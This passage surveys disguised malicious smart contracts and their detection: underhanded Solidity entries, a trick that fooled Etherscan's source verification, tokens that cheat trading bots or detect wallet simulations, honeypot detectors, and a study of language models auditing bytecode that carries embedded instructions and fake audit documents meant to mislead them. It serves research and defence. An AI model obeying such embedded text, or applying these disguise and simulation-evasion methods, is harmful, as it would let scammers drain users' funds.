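Michael Zhu, who came third, used a comment that is true but irrelevant. In his program, people bid for NFTs, tokens that each represent a unique item. The contract files each bid under a key made by combining the addresses of the NFT contract and the payment token with an operation called XOR. In the comment, he says nobody could find another pair of addresses with the same key. But XOR gives the same result in either order, so swapping the two addresses produces the same key.

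NFTs and ordinary tokens use a transfer function with the same name and inputs. The last input is an amount for an ordinary token but an item number for an NFT. A cheating seller can therefore swap the token and NFT addresses when accepting a bid, and the contract takes an NFT from the bidder instead of the payment. The judge samczsun thought readers might easily spot this in an underhanded contest, where they expect a trick.

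### The 2024 contest and changes to Solidity

Entrants in the 2024 Underhanded Solidity Contest had to write programs that misuse transient storage, which Ethereum had recently introduced. Transient storage keeps data only until the end of a transaction and costs less than ordinary storage. Mehta (2024) reports in *Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest 2024* that only four of the eight submissions were valid, and the judges awarded one prize.

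Persoon won it with a contract meant to run on many blockchains. Some of them don't support transient storage, so the contract uses ordinary storage there instead. Ordinary storage keeps its contents after the transaction ends, so a value that should have disappeared can still be there the next time someone calls the contract. A reader will take the two kinds of storage as interchangeable because the program writes and reads the same values either way. An auditor who tested only on Ethereum would not see the problem. Åkesson's warhead detector similarly gave false results on only some types of computer.

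The judges disagreed about why the contest had gone so badly. Gonçalo Sá saw the low number of entries as a sign that the compiler had matured. Hadrien Croubois called the contest disappointing and wondered whether transient storage was safe or whether developers had held back. The theme may also have discouraged entries. Programmers could use transient storage only through inline assembly, which the contest rules had always described as suspicious, and the judge Anton Permenev thought this put people off. Four valid entries on one narrow feature are too few to show that malicious code had become harder to disguise.

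One aim of the contests was to find flaws in the language. After the 2020 contest, Reitwiessner proposed that Solidity reject text-direction changes that continue past the end of a comment, and asked the makers of code editors to highlight them. The clearest sign that the contests affected the team's work is in the Solidity team's notes for an October 2024 design meeting. The notes record that an inadequate check for uninitialized storage pointers had been central to one contest entry, and that the problem should therefore get a higher priority. A fault of this kind was behind the uninitialised struct honeypots, which version 0.5.0 was supposed to prevent.

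Other changes to the language have made old tricks obsolete. Since version 0.8, Solidity code stops with an error when a subtraction goes below zero, so Moore's line would no longer produce an enormous limit. The new check doesn't cover bit shifts, which move a number's binary digits left or right, and William Bowling's 2022 entry used them. Permenev noted that programmers seldom use bit shifts in Solidity, so they attract attention.

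### Source code that doesn't match the program

All these auditors assumed that the source code they read had been compiled into the program on the blockchain. Etherscan's check is meant to guarantee this, but in 2022 samczsun, who worked for the investment company Paradigm, found a way around the check and based a puzzle on that method.

Solidity adds a block of metadata to each compiled program, including a fingerprint that doesn't affect what the program does. Etherscan therefore ignored this block when it compared a program with its source. Paradigm's *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2022) explains that the site found the block by its characteristic bytes. The puzzle's source contains two constants that look like ordinary addresses but compile to bytes resembling the start and end of a metadata block. Before deploying the contract, samczsun replaced the instructions between them. Etherscan skipped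 the altered instructions and reported that the source matched.

The gap had room for only 31 bytes of hidden instructions, so samczsun put the rest in the real metadata, which Etherscan also ignored. The visible source is a pinball game in which players submit data to score points, and the hidden instructions give a large bonus to anyone who finds them. To discourage people from looking there, samczsun made that part of the source appear to work only for one account. Etherscan had not yet fixed the flaw when the puzzle appeared.

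A false match can mislead analysis tools as well as human readers. *Abusing the Ethereum Smart Contract Verification Services for Fun and Profit* (2023) notes that many research projects and commercial products take their source code from services such as Etherscan, Blockscout and Sourcify. If that source is wrong, a tool will give the wrong answer even when its method is sound.

Source and program can also differ when Etherscan's check works properly. With certain settings, versions 0.8.13 to 0.8.16 of the Solidity compiler could remove an instruction to store a value. HackerNoon's *Exploiting a Solidity Optimizer Bug That Removes Storage Writes* describes a contract on a test network whose source contains such an instruction but whose compiled program doesn't. Etherscan correctly confirmed the match, because recompiling the source with the same faulty compiler repeats the mistake. Version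 0.8.17 fixed the bug.

### How a sandwich trade works

Trading bots, by contrast, have seconds to decide whether to trade a token they may never have encountered. Many profit from sandwich trades, in which a bot buys a token just before another person's purchase and sells it just after. This is possible because transactions usually wait in public view before a block includes them.

Many decentralized exchanges set prices by keeping the product of the two amounts in a pool constant. In a pool with 100 ether and 100,000 tokens, that product is 10 million. A buyer who pays 10 ether brings the pool's ether to 110. Ignoring fees, the pool must then hold 10,000,000/110, or about 90,909 tokens, so the buyer receives about 9,091.

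A bot that detects this purchase in advance can pay in 10 ether first and receive the 9,091 tokens itself. The person's 10 ether then buys only 7,576 tokens. When the bot sells its tokens back to the pool, it receives about 11.8 ether, a profit of 1.8 ether at that person's expense.

Buyers can protect themselves by limiting slippage, the difference between the price they expect and the price they pay. A high limit attracts bots. Fortune (2022) reported that so many bots were competing on Ethereum that traders had begun sending bots to smaller blockchains.

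Sandwich attacks used to be risky because the bot's purchase could go through while its sale failed. Traders then began to bundle the purchase, the victim's trade and the sale, so that either all three ran or none did. Many traders came to regard the profits as risk-free.

### Salmonella

In March 2021 the trader Nathan Worsley created a token called Salmonella to show that they were wrong. It follows the standard interface for Ethereum tokens and works normally for two accounts that he chose. If anyone else sells or sends the token, the recipient gets only 10 percent of the stated amount, but the contract records a transfer of the full amount in the event log. Ethereum doesn't check that events are true, so a contract can log a transfer that never happened.

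Worsley set up a pool of Salmonella and ether and placed large purchases of his own token as bait. CoinDesk (2021) reports that he gave these purchases generous slippage limits and low transaction fees, so that they waited in the queue. Bots belonging to Ethermine, a group of Ethereum miners, bought Salmonella ahead of him. With the numbers in the example above, a bot that expected 9,091 tokens would have received 909. The bots' sales then failed, and their ether stayed in Worsley's pool.

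Worsley said the first bot he caught lost over 68 ether within a few hours, and a second lost another 35 soon afterwards. Together, that is about as much as Ishimaki and Omote estimated was lost to all 323 flagged honeypots. He also emptied about 17 other bots' contracts, which held smaller sums. His profits fell within days as the bots' owners adjusted their programs. His figures are self-reported and he had an interest in telling a good story, although CoinDesk's report supports his description of the method.

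Worsley did almost nothing to hide the cheating from a human reader. The function that makes the transfer is short, and it stores the reduced payment in a variable called `trapAmount`. The bots had no defense against this because they relied on the token's standard interface and never examined the code behind it. (Trap tokens aimed at ordinary holders use similar hidden conditions.)

### Tokens that cheat only on the real blockchain

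Bot owners responded by simulating each sandwich before sending it. The bot runs the three transactions on a copy of the blockchain's current state and drops the trade if it wouldn't make a profit. Zellic, a security company, describes a second safeguard, in which the bot pays the builder of the block only if the trade makes money, so the builder has no reason to include a losing one.

Some token creators then found a way to distinguish a simulation from the real blockchain. Their tokens checked whether the current block was being built by Flashbots, a service that many bots used. In a simulation it wasn't, so the token behaved normally and the trade looked profitable, but in a real Flashbots block the token paid out only a fraction. The token itself also paid the builder, which got around the second safeguard and let the bot's losing purchase go through.

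Salmonella cheated in both simulations and real trades, so an ordinary test run could expose it. These later tokens used the same cheating mechanism but added a trigger that the bots' tests never set off.

### The red pill

Wallets, the programs people use to manage their cryptocurrency, also simulate transactions. Before a user approves a transaction, the wallet runs it privately and shows how much money the user would gain or lose. Zengo, a wallet company, tested whether a contract could detect the simulation. It called the attack "red pill", after the pill in the film *The Matrix* that reveals to people that they live in a simulation. Vumetric's *Coinbase Wallet 'Red Pill' flaw allowed attacks to evade detection* covered the findings on 21 March 2023.

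Solidity programs can read facts about the current block, such as its time and its producer's address. The `COINBASE` instruction, which is unrelated to the company Coinbase, returns the producer's address. A simulated transaction isn't in a real block, so it has no producer. Zengo's *Security vulnerability in popular web3 transaction simulation solutions* explains that some simulators filled in an address of all zeros, which a real block would not have.

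Zengo built a contract that used this difference and tested it with Coinbase's wallet on Polygon, another blockchain. The wallet's simulation showed that a user who sent 0.1 MATIC, worth about 10 cents, would get back about $30 in a version of ether. When the user sent the real transaction, the contract kept the 10 cents and returned nothing. Zengo points out that the user would have been better off without the simulation, because its result was the main reason to send the money.

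Almost every simulator that Zengo inspected was vulnerable to at least one version of the attack. Cybersecurity Help names Coinbase, Rabby Wallet, Pocket Universe, Fire and Blowfish among the affected products and reports that all the vendors had released fixes. Zengo's post lists another, unnamed browser extension as not yet fixed.

The simple repair was to have the simulator fill in a realistic value, such as the producer of the previous block, instead of zeros. The same producer sometimes makes two blocks in a row, so the value no longer proves that a transaction is simulated.

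A contract could still treat a repeated producer as a likely sign of a simulation, but this would be expensive. Suppose that the simulator always uses the previous producer and that a real block repeats it with probability q. If the contract in Zengo's demonstration paid out $30 at every repetition, it would take 10 cents from each victim but lose $30 in a fraction q of real transactions. The expected profit per victim, in dollars, would be

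0.10 − 30q

which is negative if q is greater than 1/300. The attacker could offer a smaller reward, although fewer people would then take the bait, or look for another value that the simulator gets wrong.

Zengo later published a test contract that wallet developers can use to look for such differences. Zengo's *Web3 Transaction Simulation White Paper* (2025) also describes problems that realistic block data can't solve. Simulators often rely on event logs to determine what a transaction did, so false events like Salmonella's can make them report the wrong result. The blockchain's state can also change between the simulation and the real transaction.

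Thieves have exploited the delay between simulating a transaction and running it. Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* reports that one user lost 143.45 ether, about $461,000. In such attacks, according to SC Media, a fake website offers the user a small payment, and the simulation correctly shows a gain. The attacker then changes data stored in the contract before the user's transaction runs, so that the transaction empties the wallet. The contract doesn't need to detect the simulation, because the attacker knows roughly when it takes place.

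### Disguises for more than one reader

The eight judges missed a fault in Richards's exchange that an automatic test would have exposed, while a clause in Worsley's token trapped the bots, though a person could have found it by reading one function. An auditor who both reads and tests contracts would probably have caught either flaw.

However, a contract can be written to defeat both source code review and simulation. The honeypot `TestToken` used off-screen code to hide its logic from readers and a block-number check to detect tests. If a program can reliably distinguish a simulation from a real transaction, running more simulations adds no protection unless the tester finds and removes the difference it detects.

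## Automated detectors for honeypots and trap tokens, 2019 to 2026

Symbolic execution follows both sides of each condition, so it can find a trap that a contract hides from simulations. Torres and colleagues used it in HoneyBadger, the tool that found their 282 honeypots. Later researchers trained classifiers on the code and payment records of known honeypots. By 2026 some had turned to tokens that cheat ordinary investors and compared them with an honest token.

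### How HoneyBadger works

HoneyBadger reads bytecode, because most contracts had no published source. As *The Art of The Scam* explains, it works in three stages.

HoneyBadger starts with symbolic execution. It divides a contract's bytecode into blocks of instructions that always run together and follows the jumps between them. For each path, it collects the conditions that an input must meet to follow it. A program called a solver then determines whether any input can meet them all. If none can, the path is infeasible.

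Most tools save time by skipping infeasible paths, since code that can never run can do no harm. HoneyBadger keeps these paths because a honeypot may lure victims into sending money with a payout in code that can never run.

HoneyBadger then checks that money can enter and leave the contract, because a honeypot must accept the victim's payment and let the author withdraw it. It looks for a path that accepts a payment above zero, and for an instruction that sends ether or destroys the contract and pays out its balance. Of the 151,935 different programs that Torres and colleagues analyzed, 48,487 could both receive and send money.

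HoneyBadger's last stage applies a separate rule for each of the eight known techniques. The rule for balance disorder is the simplest. In these honeypots, a payment v reaches the payout only if v ≥ B + v, where B is the bait. No payment can satisfy this when B > 0, so the payout is on an infeasible path. The rule therefore works only if the analysis assumes some bait. HoneyBadger reports a balance disorder when it finds, in an infeasible block, a transfer of the payment plus the contract's balance. A tool that skipped infeasible paths would find only a function that accepts money and does nothing with it.

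Other rules are less exact, because compiling a contract removes information. Source code shows when two contracts declare a variable called `owner`, but bytecode contains only numbered storage locations. To find an inheritance disorder, HoneyBadger looks for a contract that saves the caller's address in a location it never uses again and checks callers against a different location before paying out. To find a hidden state update, it looks for a payout that depends on a stored value that another function can change without a payment. A legitimate contract with a switch for pausing withdrawals could also match this rule.

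The rules describe what a contract does instead of searching for known pieces of code. Torres and colleagues found that two honeypots that used the same technique could have very different bytecode. The least similar pair of hidden state update contracts was 11 percent similar.

### What the 87 percent measures

Torres and colleagues collected all 2,019,434 contracts from the first 6.5 million blocks of Ethereum. More than 92 percent were exact copies of others, leaving 151,935 distinct programs. HoneyBadger took a median of 31 seconds per program and finished 98 percent within the 30-minute limit.

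It flagged 460 programs. The researchers read the 323 whose source code they could get and confirmed 282 as honeypots, a precision of 87 percent.

| Technique | Flagged, with source | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance disorder | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Inheritance disorder | 48 | 41 | 85% |
| Skip empty string literal | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Type deduction overflow | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Uninitialised struct | 32 | 32 | 100% |
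| Hidden state update | 164 | 134 | 82% |
| Hidden transfer | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Straw man contract | 34 | 30 | 88% |
| All | 323 | 282 | 87% |

The paper gives a "false positive rate" of 18 percent for hidden state updates, but this is the share of flags that were wrong (30 of 164), or one minus the precision. The false alarm rate, the share of honest programs that were flagged, was far lower. If nearly all the programs that HoneyBadger did not flag were honest, its 41 known mistakes amount to about 0.03 percent of honest programs. If the 137 flagged programs without source code were also all honest, the rate would still be only about 0.12 percent. Precision was well below 100 percent despite this low rate because honeypots were so rare.

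The figure of 690 honeypots in the paper's abstract includes exact copies, programs that nobody could check because their source code was unavailable, and 41 programs that turned out not to be honeypots.

Nobody checked the programs that HoneyBadger did not flag, so its detection rate on the blockchain is unknown. The tool flagged all 24 of the honeypots from which Torres and colleagues had derived the eight techniques, but this shows only that its rules fit the examples they were based on.

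### Learning from payments

Rule-based detectors can find only techniques that somebody has already described, so Camino, Torres and colleagues trained a classifier on 158,863 contracts with published source code (*A Data Science Approach for Detecting Honeypots in Ethereum*, 2019). They labeled 295 of these contracts as honeypots, using HoneyBadger's confirmed cases and their exact copies.

The classifier uses the number, size and timing of a contract's transactions, and little from the source code beyond the number of lines and the compiler settings. It does not analyze what the contract does. For each transaction, the researchers recorded whether the creator, the contract, the sender and anyone else gained or lost money, then counted how often each combination occurred. A method called XGBoost combined all this in a series of decision trees, each of which corrects errors of the earlier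 ones.

The most useful clue by far was how often a contract's creator deposited ether in it, since creators normally place the bait this way. A creator could avoid leaving this clue by depositing from a second account. About 10 percent of the honeypots had no deposit from their creator, but Camino and colleagues found no clear evidence that these creators had used other accounts.

In tests on contracts outside the training data, the classifier gave a randomly chosen honeypot a higher score than a randomly chosen other contract about 97 percent of the time. With the source code features alone, it did so 94 percent of the time. The payment features can't help classify a contract that nobody has used yet.

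For each type of honeypot, Camino and colleagues removed all examples from the training data and then tested the classifier on them, to simulate the arrival of a new technique. They also used the classifier to rank contracts that nobody had labeled as honeypots, and read the source code of the top 100. The last column of the table shows how many honeypots they found among those 100.

| Technique | Detected when left out of training | Detection rate | New honeypots in the top 100 |
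|---|---|---|---|
| Balance disorder | 17 of 20 | 85% | 1 |
| Inheritance disorder | 39 of 43 | 91% | 13 |
| Skip empty string literal | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0 |
| Type deduction overflow | 4 of 4 | 100% | 1 |
| Uninitialised struct | 37 of 39 | 95% | 6 |
| Hidden state update | 123 of 135 | 91% | 16 |
| Hidden transfer | 12 of 13 | 92% | 8 |
| Straw man contract | 28 of 31 | 90% | 5 |

Each of these test sets contained only honeypots, so a classifier that flagged every contract would have had a detection rate of 100 percent. The ranking is better evidence. Of the top 100 contracts, 57 were honeypots, while fewer than one in 500 contracts in the whole collection had that label.

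Fifty of the new honeypots used the eight known techniques, and Camino and colleagues present them as cases that HoneyBadger had missed. HoneyBadger had found 282 of the 332 honeypots with known techniques that the two studies confirmed, or 85 percent. For hidden transfers, it had found only 12 of 20, despite its perfect precision. The true rates are probably lower, since the researchers read just 100 of the remaining contracts.

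The other seven new honeypots used two techniques that HoneyBadger had no rules for. Six relied on an *unexecuted call*. In the Solidity of the time, `msg.sender.call.value(amount)()` sent money to the user. Without the final pair of parentheses, the line prepared the payment but never made it. Most versions of the compiler removed this unused code, so the bytecode contained no trace of the payment for HoneyBadger to detect.

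The seventh honeypot stored its owner's address under the name "Stephen". Anyone could pay in some ether to call a function that seemed to replace the owner. But in that function the second "e" in "Stephen" was a Cyrillic letter that looks the same on screen, so the contract saved the new owner under a different name and the real owner kept control.

### Rare honeypots and precision

A classifier's results depend strongly on the mix of contracts in its data. *SCSGuard* (Hu and Xu, 2021) trained a neural network on short sequences of bytecode, without any rules or payment records. It reports 94 percent precision and a 99 percent detection rate for honeypots, but it used 412 honeypots and only 1,000 of the 7,799 safe contracts collected.

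At that mix, their figures imply a false alarm rate of about 2.5 percent. On the 151,935 programs that HoneyBadger analyzed, the network would have made about 3,800 false accusations to find a few hundred honeypots. (The accuracy that Hu and Xu report is too low to fit this mix, so their figures may contain an error.)

In *Detecting Malicious Intents in Smart Contracts with Pre-trained Programming Language Models*, Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier on 10,000 real contracts, about 1 percent of which were honeypots. The classifier looks for ten kinds of risky feature, such as adjustable fees. Overall, it had 91 percent precision and a 95 percent detection rate, but for honeypots the figures were 58 and 69 percent.

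The published rates imply that the classifier found 77 of 112 honeypots and wrongly flagged 55 of the other 9,888 contracts. Its false alarm rate was 0.6 percent, but more than 40 percent of the contracts it flagged were not honeypots. It classified 99.1 percent of all contracts correctly, compared with 98.9 percent for a classifier that never flagged anything.

### Tokens that people can buy but not sell

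A honeypot works only on victims who read its code and hope to exploit it, whereas a trap token works on ordinary investors. The token's contract follows the standard interface, so wallets and exchanges handle the token normally, but hidden logic in the contract cheats ordinary holders. *TRAPHUNTER* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a token named after the television series *Squid Game*, which cost investors more than $3.3 million. Its contract let the developer sell but blocked ordinary users from selling.

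They also show how such a block works in a confirmed scam contract. Whenever anyone transfers the token, the contract first calls a function that appears to calculate a fee. This is the relevant code, slightly shortened:

```
function calculateFeesBeforeSend(address sender, address recipient, uint256 amount) {
    if (PanCakeSwapReciever[recipient]) {
        revert("Error: Can not sell this token");
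    }
    return (amount, 0);
}
function setPanCakeSwapReciever(address _recipient, bool _feeless) onlyOwner {
    PanCakeSwapReciever[_recipient] = _feeless;
}
```

The function always returns a fee of zero, and its real purpose is to check whether the owner has marked the recipient's address. A holder sells a token on a decentralized exchange such as PancakeSwap by transferring it to the exchange's pool. Once the owner marks the pool, every such transfer fails. Purchases still work because they move tokens out of the pool. The owner can also remove the mark, sell, and put it back.

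The trigger is a value that the owner can change at any time, so an investor who buys a few tokens as a test can sell them if the owner hasn't yet marked the pool. The names partly disguise the function's purpose, especially `_feeless`, which suggests that the owner is exempting an address from fees. But a person who read the function could easily tell from its error message that holders can't sell.

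### TrapHunter

Wu and colleagues built their detector, TrapHunter, on the idea that honest tokens behave similarly. Many developers base their tokens on the version in OpenZeppelin, a widely audited library of contract code. TrapHunter compares other tokens with this version to find differences in behavior.

To make the comparison, TrapHunter reduces each function to basic actions, such as checking a condition or changing a stored value, so that two ways of writing the same check look the same. It also traces the sequence of functions that a user's call sets off. When one of them reads a stored value that somebody can change through a different function, TrapHunter records the connection. In the example above, this would link a holder's transfer to `setPanCakeSwapReciever`.

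These links can expose triggers that are hard to notice when reading one function at a time. In a contract called BitDao, transfers depended on the variable `_safeOwner`, which the function `decreaseAllowance` could change. In an ordinary token, a function with this name only lowers the amount that another account may spend, but in BitDao it could also lock transfers.

TrapHunter next selects the paths that differ from the reference and gives them to a language model. The model receives the list of actions and the links, but not the source code. For each of six kinds of trap, it outputs whether the path is a trap and why. TrapHunter runs the query three times, varying the randomness of the model's answers, and takes the majority verdict.

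Finally, TrapHunter tests the suspicious path it found in the code on a copy of the blockchain. If a function might block sales, the tool makes a transfer, calls the function, and attempts the same transfer again. If the first transfer works and the second fails, TrapHunter has confirmed the trap. It can make calls from the owner's address, so it can set off triggers that an ordinary user couldn't.

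### TrapHunter's results

Wu and colleagues tested TrapHunter on 269 malicious contracts with the language models DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some contracts combined several kinds of trap, so there were 501 cases in all. The table shows the averages for the three models.

| Kind of trap | What it does | Cases | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer restriction | Blocks some transfers, such as sales | 224 | 90% | 92% |
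| Infinite mint | Lets a privileged account create tokens at will | 111 | 92% | 84% |
| Tax manipulation | Changes the fee on transfers | 71 | 95% | 76% |
| Balance tampering | Changes holders' balances directly | 59 | 28% | 80% |
| Infinite burn | Destroys holders' tokens without permission | 20 | 68% | 68% |
| Fake logs | Records events that don't match what happened | 16 | 52% | 83% |
| All | | 501 | 81.8% | 85.4% |

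The figure of 81.8 percent overstates precision because it averages the six precisions by number of true cases, which gives little weight to the very low precision for balance tampering. For GPT-5, the published rates imply about 153 wrong flags, 106 of them for balance tampering. Dividing the 436 correct flags by all 589 flags gives a precision of 74 percent. The same calculation for all three models gives an average of about 71 percent.

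Balance tampering causes so many errors because legitimate tokens may also change balances directly, for example to pay out rewards. The comparison correctly finds a difference from the reference, but the model's explanation for it is a guess.

The detection rate is uncertain too. The 436 detections with GPT-5 were counted before the replay, which confirmed only 373 of them. Wu and colleagues give two explanations for the other 63. In one passage, they say the replay mostly failed because it couldn't recreate the right conditions, which would make these real traps. In another, they say all 63 were the model's mistakes, in which case they shouldn't count as detections. Counting only the confirmed cases would lower the detection rate from 87 to 74 percent.

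With GPT-5, TrapHunter missed 65 cases. In 20 of them it traced no path through the trap, so the model received no relevant path to assess. In the other 45 the model received a relevant path but didn't identify the trap. DeepSeek-V3 missed 99 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 55.

All three models missed the same 27. If their errors had been independent, they would have had only one or two misses in common. Unlike the pairs of students at Rice University, these models share many blind spots, partly because they all receive the same paths.

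Wu and colleagues also removed parts of TrapHunter to see what each contributed, using GPT-5:

| Version | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 83% | 87% |
| Without the reduction to basic actions | 58% | 71% |
| Without the links between functions | 58% | 65% |
| Without the language model | 99% | 50% |

Without the links, the detection rate for tax manipulation fell from 76 to 26 percent. These traps typically have one function that charges the fee and another that changes it, and neither looks suspicious alone.

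Without the language model, TrapHunter treated every path as suspicious and tried to trigger a trap with more than five million generated transactions per contract. The traps it reported were almost always real, but it missed half the traps and nearly all cases of tax manipulation. The language model therefore mainly helps TrapHunter find traps that automatic testing fails to trigger. With the language model, TrapHunter took between two and a half and fifteen minutes per contract, depending on which model it used. The older tool Pied-Piper took about ten seconds but covered fewer kinds of trap.

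The main test included only malicious contracts, so it couldn't measure how often TrapHunter flags a legitimate token. Some evidence on this comes from 48 recent Ethereum contracts that Wu and colleagues inspected by hand. They judged 25 to be malicious, and TrapHunter with GPT-5 flagged all 25. It also flagged 6 of the 23 legitimate ones, a false alarm rate of 26 percent. These verdicts came before the replay, which might have removed some of the false alarms.

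The precision was 81 percent only because more than half of these contracts were traps. If one token in 20 were a trap, the same detection and false alarm rates would give a precision of about 17 percent. The false alarm rate is a rough estimate, however, because it is based on only 23 honest contracts.

### With and without a reference program

Torres and colleagues had to write a rule for every trick that HoneyBadger could find. A detector that uses a reference needs only an example of honest behavior, and a new trick can still show up as a difference from that example. TrapHunter uses only part of this advantage, because it prompts the model about six kinds of trap and has replay rules for those six.

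A reference also reduces the amount of code a reader has to understand, so the Rice University exercise barred students from comparing the rigged programs with the original.

Tennenholtz's program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, which is the strictest comparison of this kind and requires no judgment of intent. TrapHunter accepts some variations, so it has to distinguish harmless changes from malicious ones, and many of its mistakes are in making that distinction.

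Many contracts have no obvious reference to compare them with. Thousands of tokens are supposed to do the same thing, but honeypots are typically disguised as a guessing game, a lottery or a small bank with an apparent weakness, and these have no standard version. Entrants in the underhanded contests likewise wrote new programs for new tasks. A reader can compare such a program with a description of what it should do, but only if someone has written a description precise enough to expose the fault.

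Even a good reference helps only with code the reader can see. Wu and colleagues left out contracts whose malicious logic was in a separate contract, because that contract's source is often unavailable. The straw man honeypots hid their trap in a separate contract too.

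## Language models as readers of disguised code, 2025 and 2026

The language model in Wu and colleagues' TrapHunter works from a prepared list of a token's suspicious actions. A police officer examining a suspicious contract may have only its bytecode and a general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT. Timo Schefold, who works on digital financial investigations at a state criminal police office in Germany, tested how well models read the bytecode of contracts written to mislead them.

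If a language model misclassifies a contract designed to steal as one that a hacker exploited, the police may search for an outsider who doesn't exist and overlook the contract's author.

### Nine disguised drains and four controls

*The Deception Delta* (Schefold, 2026) uses 13 contracts written for the study. Two are honest. Each of the other 11 contains a drain, a mechanism that lets a privileged account take users' deposits. Nine of these drains are disguised and two are not.

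He gave the 13 contracts to 22 models from seven companies, using six prompts and repeating each combination five times. Of the 8,580 planned runs, 8,528 produced a usable answer. In each run, the model received the bytecode as one long string of digits and letters and had one attempt to write an assessment with a risk rating from 1 to 5. It had no tools, source code or transaction history.

A model counted as detecting a drain only if it described how the drain worked. General suspicion and invented mechanisms didn't count. The models detected the undisguised drains in 41.0 percent of runs and the disguised ones in 21.0 percent, a difference of 20 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 17.2 to 22.8).

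The models missed most of the drains that nobody had tried to hide. The two undisguised contracts contain the same drain, but one has descriptive text and the other has only generic error messages. The models detected the drain 49.8 percent of the time with the descriptive text and 32.1 percent of the time without it. They relied heavily on text, which a dishonest author can change more easily than any other part of a program.

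The disguises were of three kinds:

| Kind of disguise | Contracts | Drain detected | Correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural: the code's arrangement hides the theft | 5 | 11.1% | 10% |
| Embedded instructions: text in the contract tells the model what to conclude or do | 2 | 29.3% | 29% |
| Misleading text: written claims that the contract is safe | 2 | 37.7% | 21% |
| All disguised contracts | 9 | 21.0% | 17% |

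The last column is calculated from Schefold's figures for each contract and excludes runs in which the model described the drain correctly but judged it harmless. By that count, misleading text disguised the drain better than embedded instructions did, although the detection rates suggest the opposite.

Structural disguises worked best by either measure. They spread the theft over several steps that each look harmless, keep the revealing details out of the code, or surround the drain with a lot of legitimate code. The models detected the hardest of these contracts in only 2.3 percent of runs. Longer contracts were not harder overall. The longest had more than 30 harmless functions, but the models found its drain more often than the drains in two shorter ones. All the contracts were small, however, so this is weak evidence about programs the size of a voting system.

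Detection rates varied widely between models. Claude Opus detected about three quarters of the disguised drains and Claude Sonnet almost two thirds. GPT-5.2 detected 51.5 percent when it reasoned at length before answering and 30.7 percent when it didn't. Extra reasoning made little difference to the two Claude models. Most of the 22 models detected fewer than 15 percent, and no model did consistently well on the three hardest contracts.

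Schefold also ran two widely used analysis tools, Slither and Mythril, on the contracts, and neither identified any of the drains. Such tools mostly look for known kinds of mistakes, and each step of these drains is something a legitimate contract might do.

### Describing the theft and excusing it

The models detected one contract more often than any other, in 49.4 percent of runs, but that contract also most often led them to decide against raising an alarm. It adds about four kilobytes of fabricated audit documents to a contract with a structural disguise, and the documents describe the theft as a routine accounting step.

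Schefold compares two answers about the contract. Both explain that it sets all users' balances to zero and sends the money to a single address. One gives it the highest risk rating, 5. The other gives it a 2 and, although there had been no audit, remarks that "the Zellic audit reference is consistent with a legitimate project."

Schefold uses the term "rationalization" for the failure in the second answer, in which the model correctly describes the harmful mechanism and then judges it harmless. Some students in the Hack-a-Vote exercise also found planted code but did not report the right problem, in their case because they misunderstood what the code did.

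To measure whether the models had perceived the drain, Schefold's headline figures include as detections the rationalized answers, in which a model described the drain but excused it. For the fake-audit contract, the models described the drain in 326 of 660 runs but excused it in 205 of those. They raised a correct alarm in the other 121, or 18 percent of all runs. Counting every rationalized answer in the study as a miss widens the detection gap between undisguised and disguised drains from 20.0 to 23.9 points.

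Even so, the fake audit made the contract easier to catch. Without it, the models detected the drain in 3.5 percent of runs and raised a correct alarm in about 3 percent. The documents had to mention the mechanism to excuse it, which drew the models' attention to it. Nearly all of the improvement came from the strongest models. Claude Opus, without extended reasoning, raised a correct alarm 90 percentage points more often with the documents. For most models other than GPT-5.2 and the Claude family, the difference was about 3 points or less. Those weaker models sometimes used the documents to describe the drain, but seldom to recognize it as theft.

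Some models also trusted contracts that had no fake audit. One structural disguise depends on a stored value, and some models understood how the contract could be drained but assumed that nobody could change the value, because they saw no function that could change it. With the longest contract, some models took the amount of well-organized code as a sign of professional work.

Extended reasoning can also lead a model to excuse more of the disguised drains. Claude Sonnet detected almost the same share with and without it, but excused 23 of 170 with it and 11 of 173 without it.

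A rationalized answer is probably worse for the person who receives it than a plain miss, because it shows that the model looked at the right place and offers a reason not to worry. Before revealing the truth, Schefold had six other models rate how convincing 50 answers were. On a four-point scale, rationalized answers averaged 3.36, answers with an invented drain 3.26, and misses 2.96. The models therefore found both kinds of detailed but wrong answer more convincing than a vague miss.

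The Underhanded C Contest gave points for a fault that its author could explain away once someone found it. The fake audit included such an explanation in advance, and the models repeated it to their users.

### Alarms about honest contracts

One of the two honest contracts is an ordinary token with no privileged way to withdraw funds. The other is a vault with the same general design and owner-only function as the fake-audit contract, but calling that function only updates the vault's accounts.

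The models claimed to find a drain in the honest vault in 6.8 percent of runs, but they rated its risk 3 or higher in 69.3 percent. They rated the fake-audit contract 3 or higher in 69.2 percent of runs, so the ratings couldn't be used to distinguish the two contracts. High ratings for the honest vault weren't necessarily mistakes, since its owner can pause it and restrict users. Schefold counted a warning about these powers as correct as long as the model didn't also claim that the owner could take the money.

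As with the earlier detectors, precision would be low if most contracts were honest. If one vault in 20 had a drain like the one in the fake-audit contract, the models would correctly flag about 9 of every 1,000 vaults and wrongly flag about 65, so at most 12 percent of the flagged vaults would have the drain.

Some models also invented drains in contracts that contained a real one. Schefold examined runs of 12 models without extended reasoning on four disguised contracts, with a prompt that made them work through a checklist. In about three quarters of those runs, the models described a mechanism that wasn't there. Making their output less random reduced this only to 70 percent. A user who rejects every contract with a reported drain would have been safe from these four, but for the wrong reason, and would presumably reject many honest contracts too.

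### Warnings in the prompt

Two of the six prompts told the model to analyze all of the bytecode and ignore any instructions embedded in it. Another warned that contracts may contain deliberately misleading elements. On average, neither the instructions nor the warning improved detection. Across all six prompts, the detection rate stayed between 19.4 and 22.6 percent for the disguised drains, and between 9.5 and 13.0 percent for structural disguises.

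Telling models to ignore embedded instructions changed the average by −0.1 points in one pair of prompts and +1.2 in the other. Results for individual models changed more. In the first pair, one model improved by 12.7 points and another got worse by 13.3, so adding such a sentence won't necessarily help a particular model.

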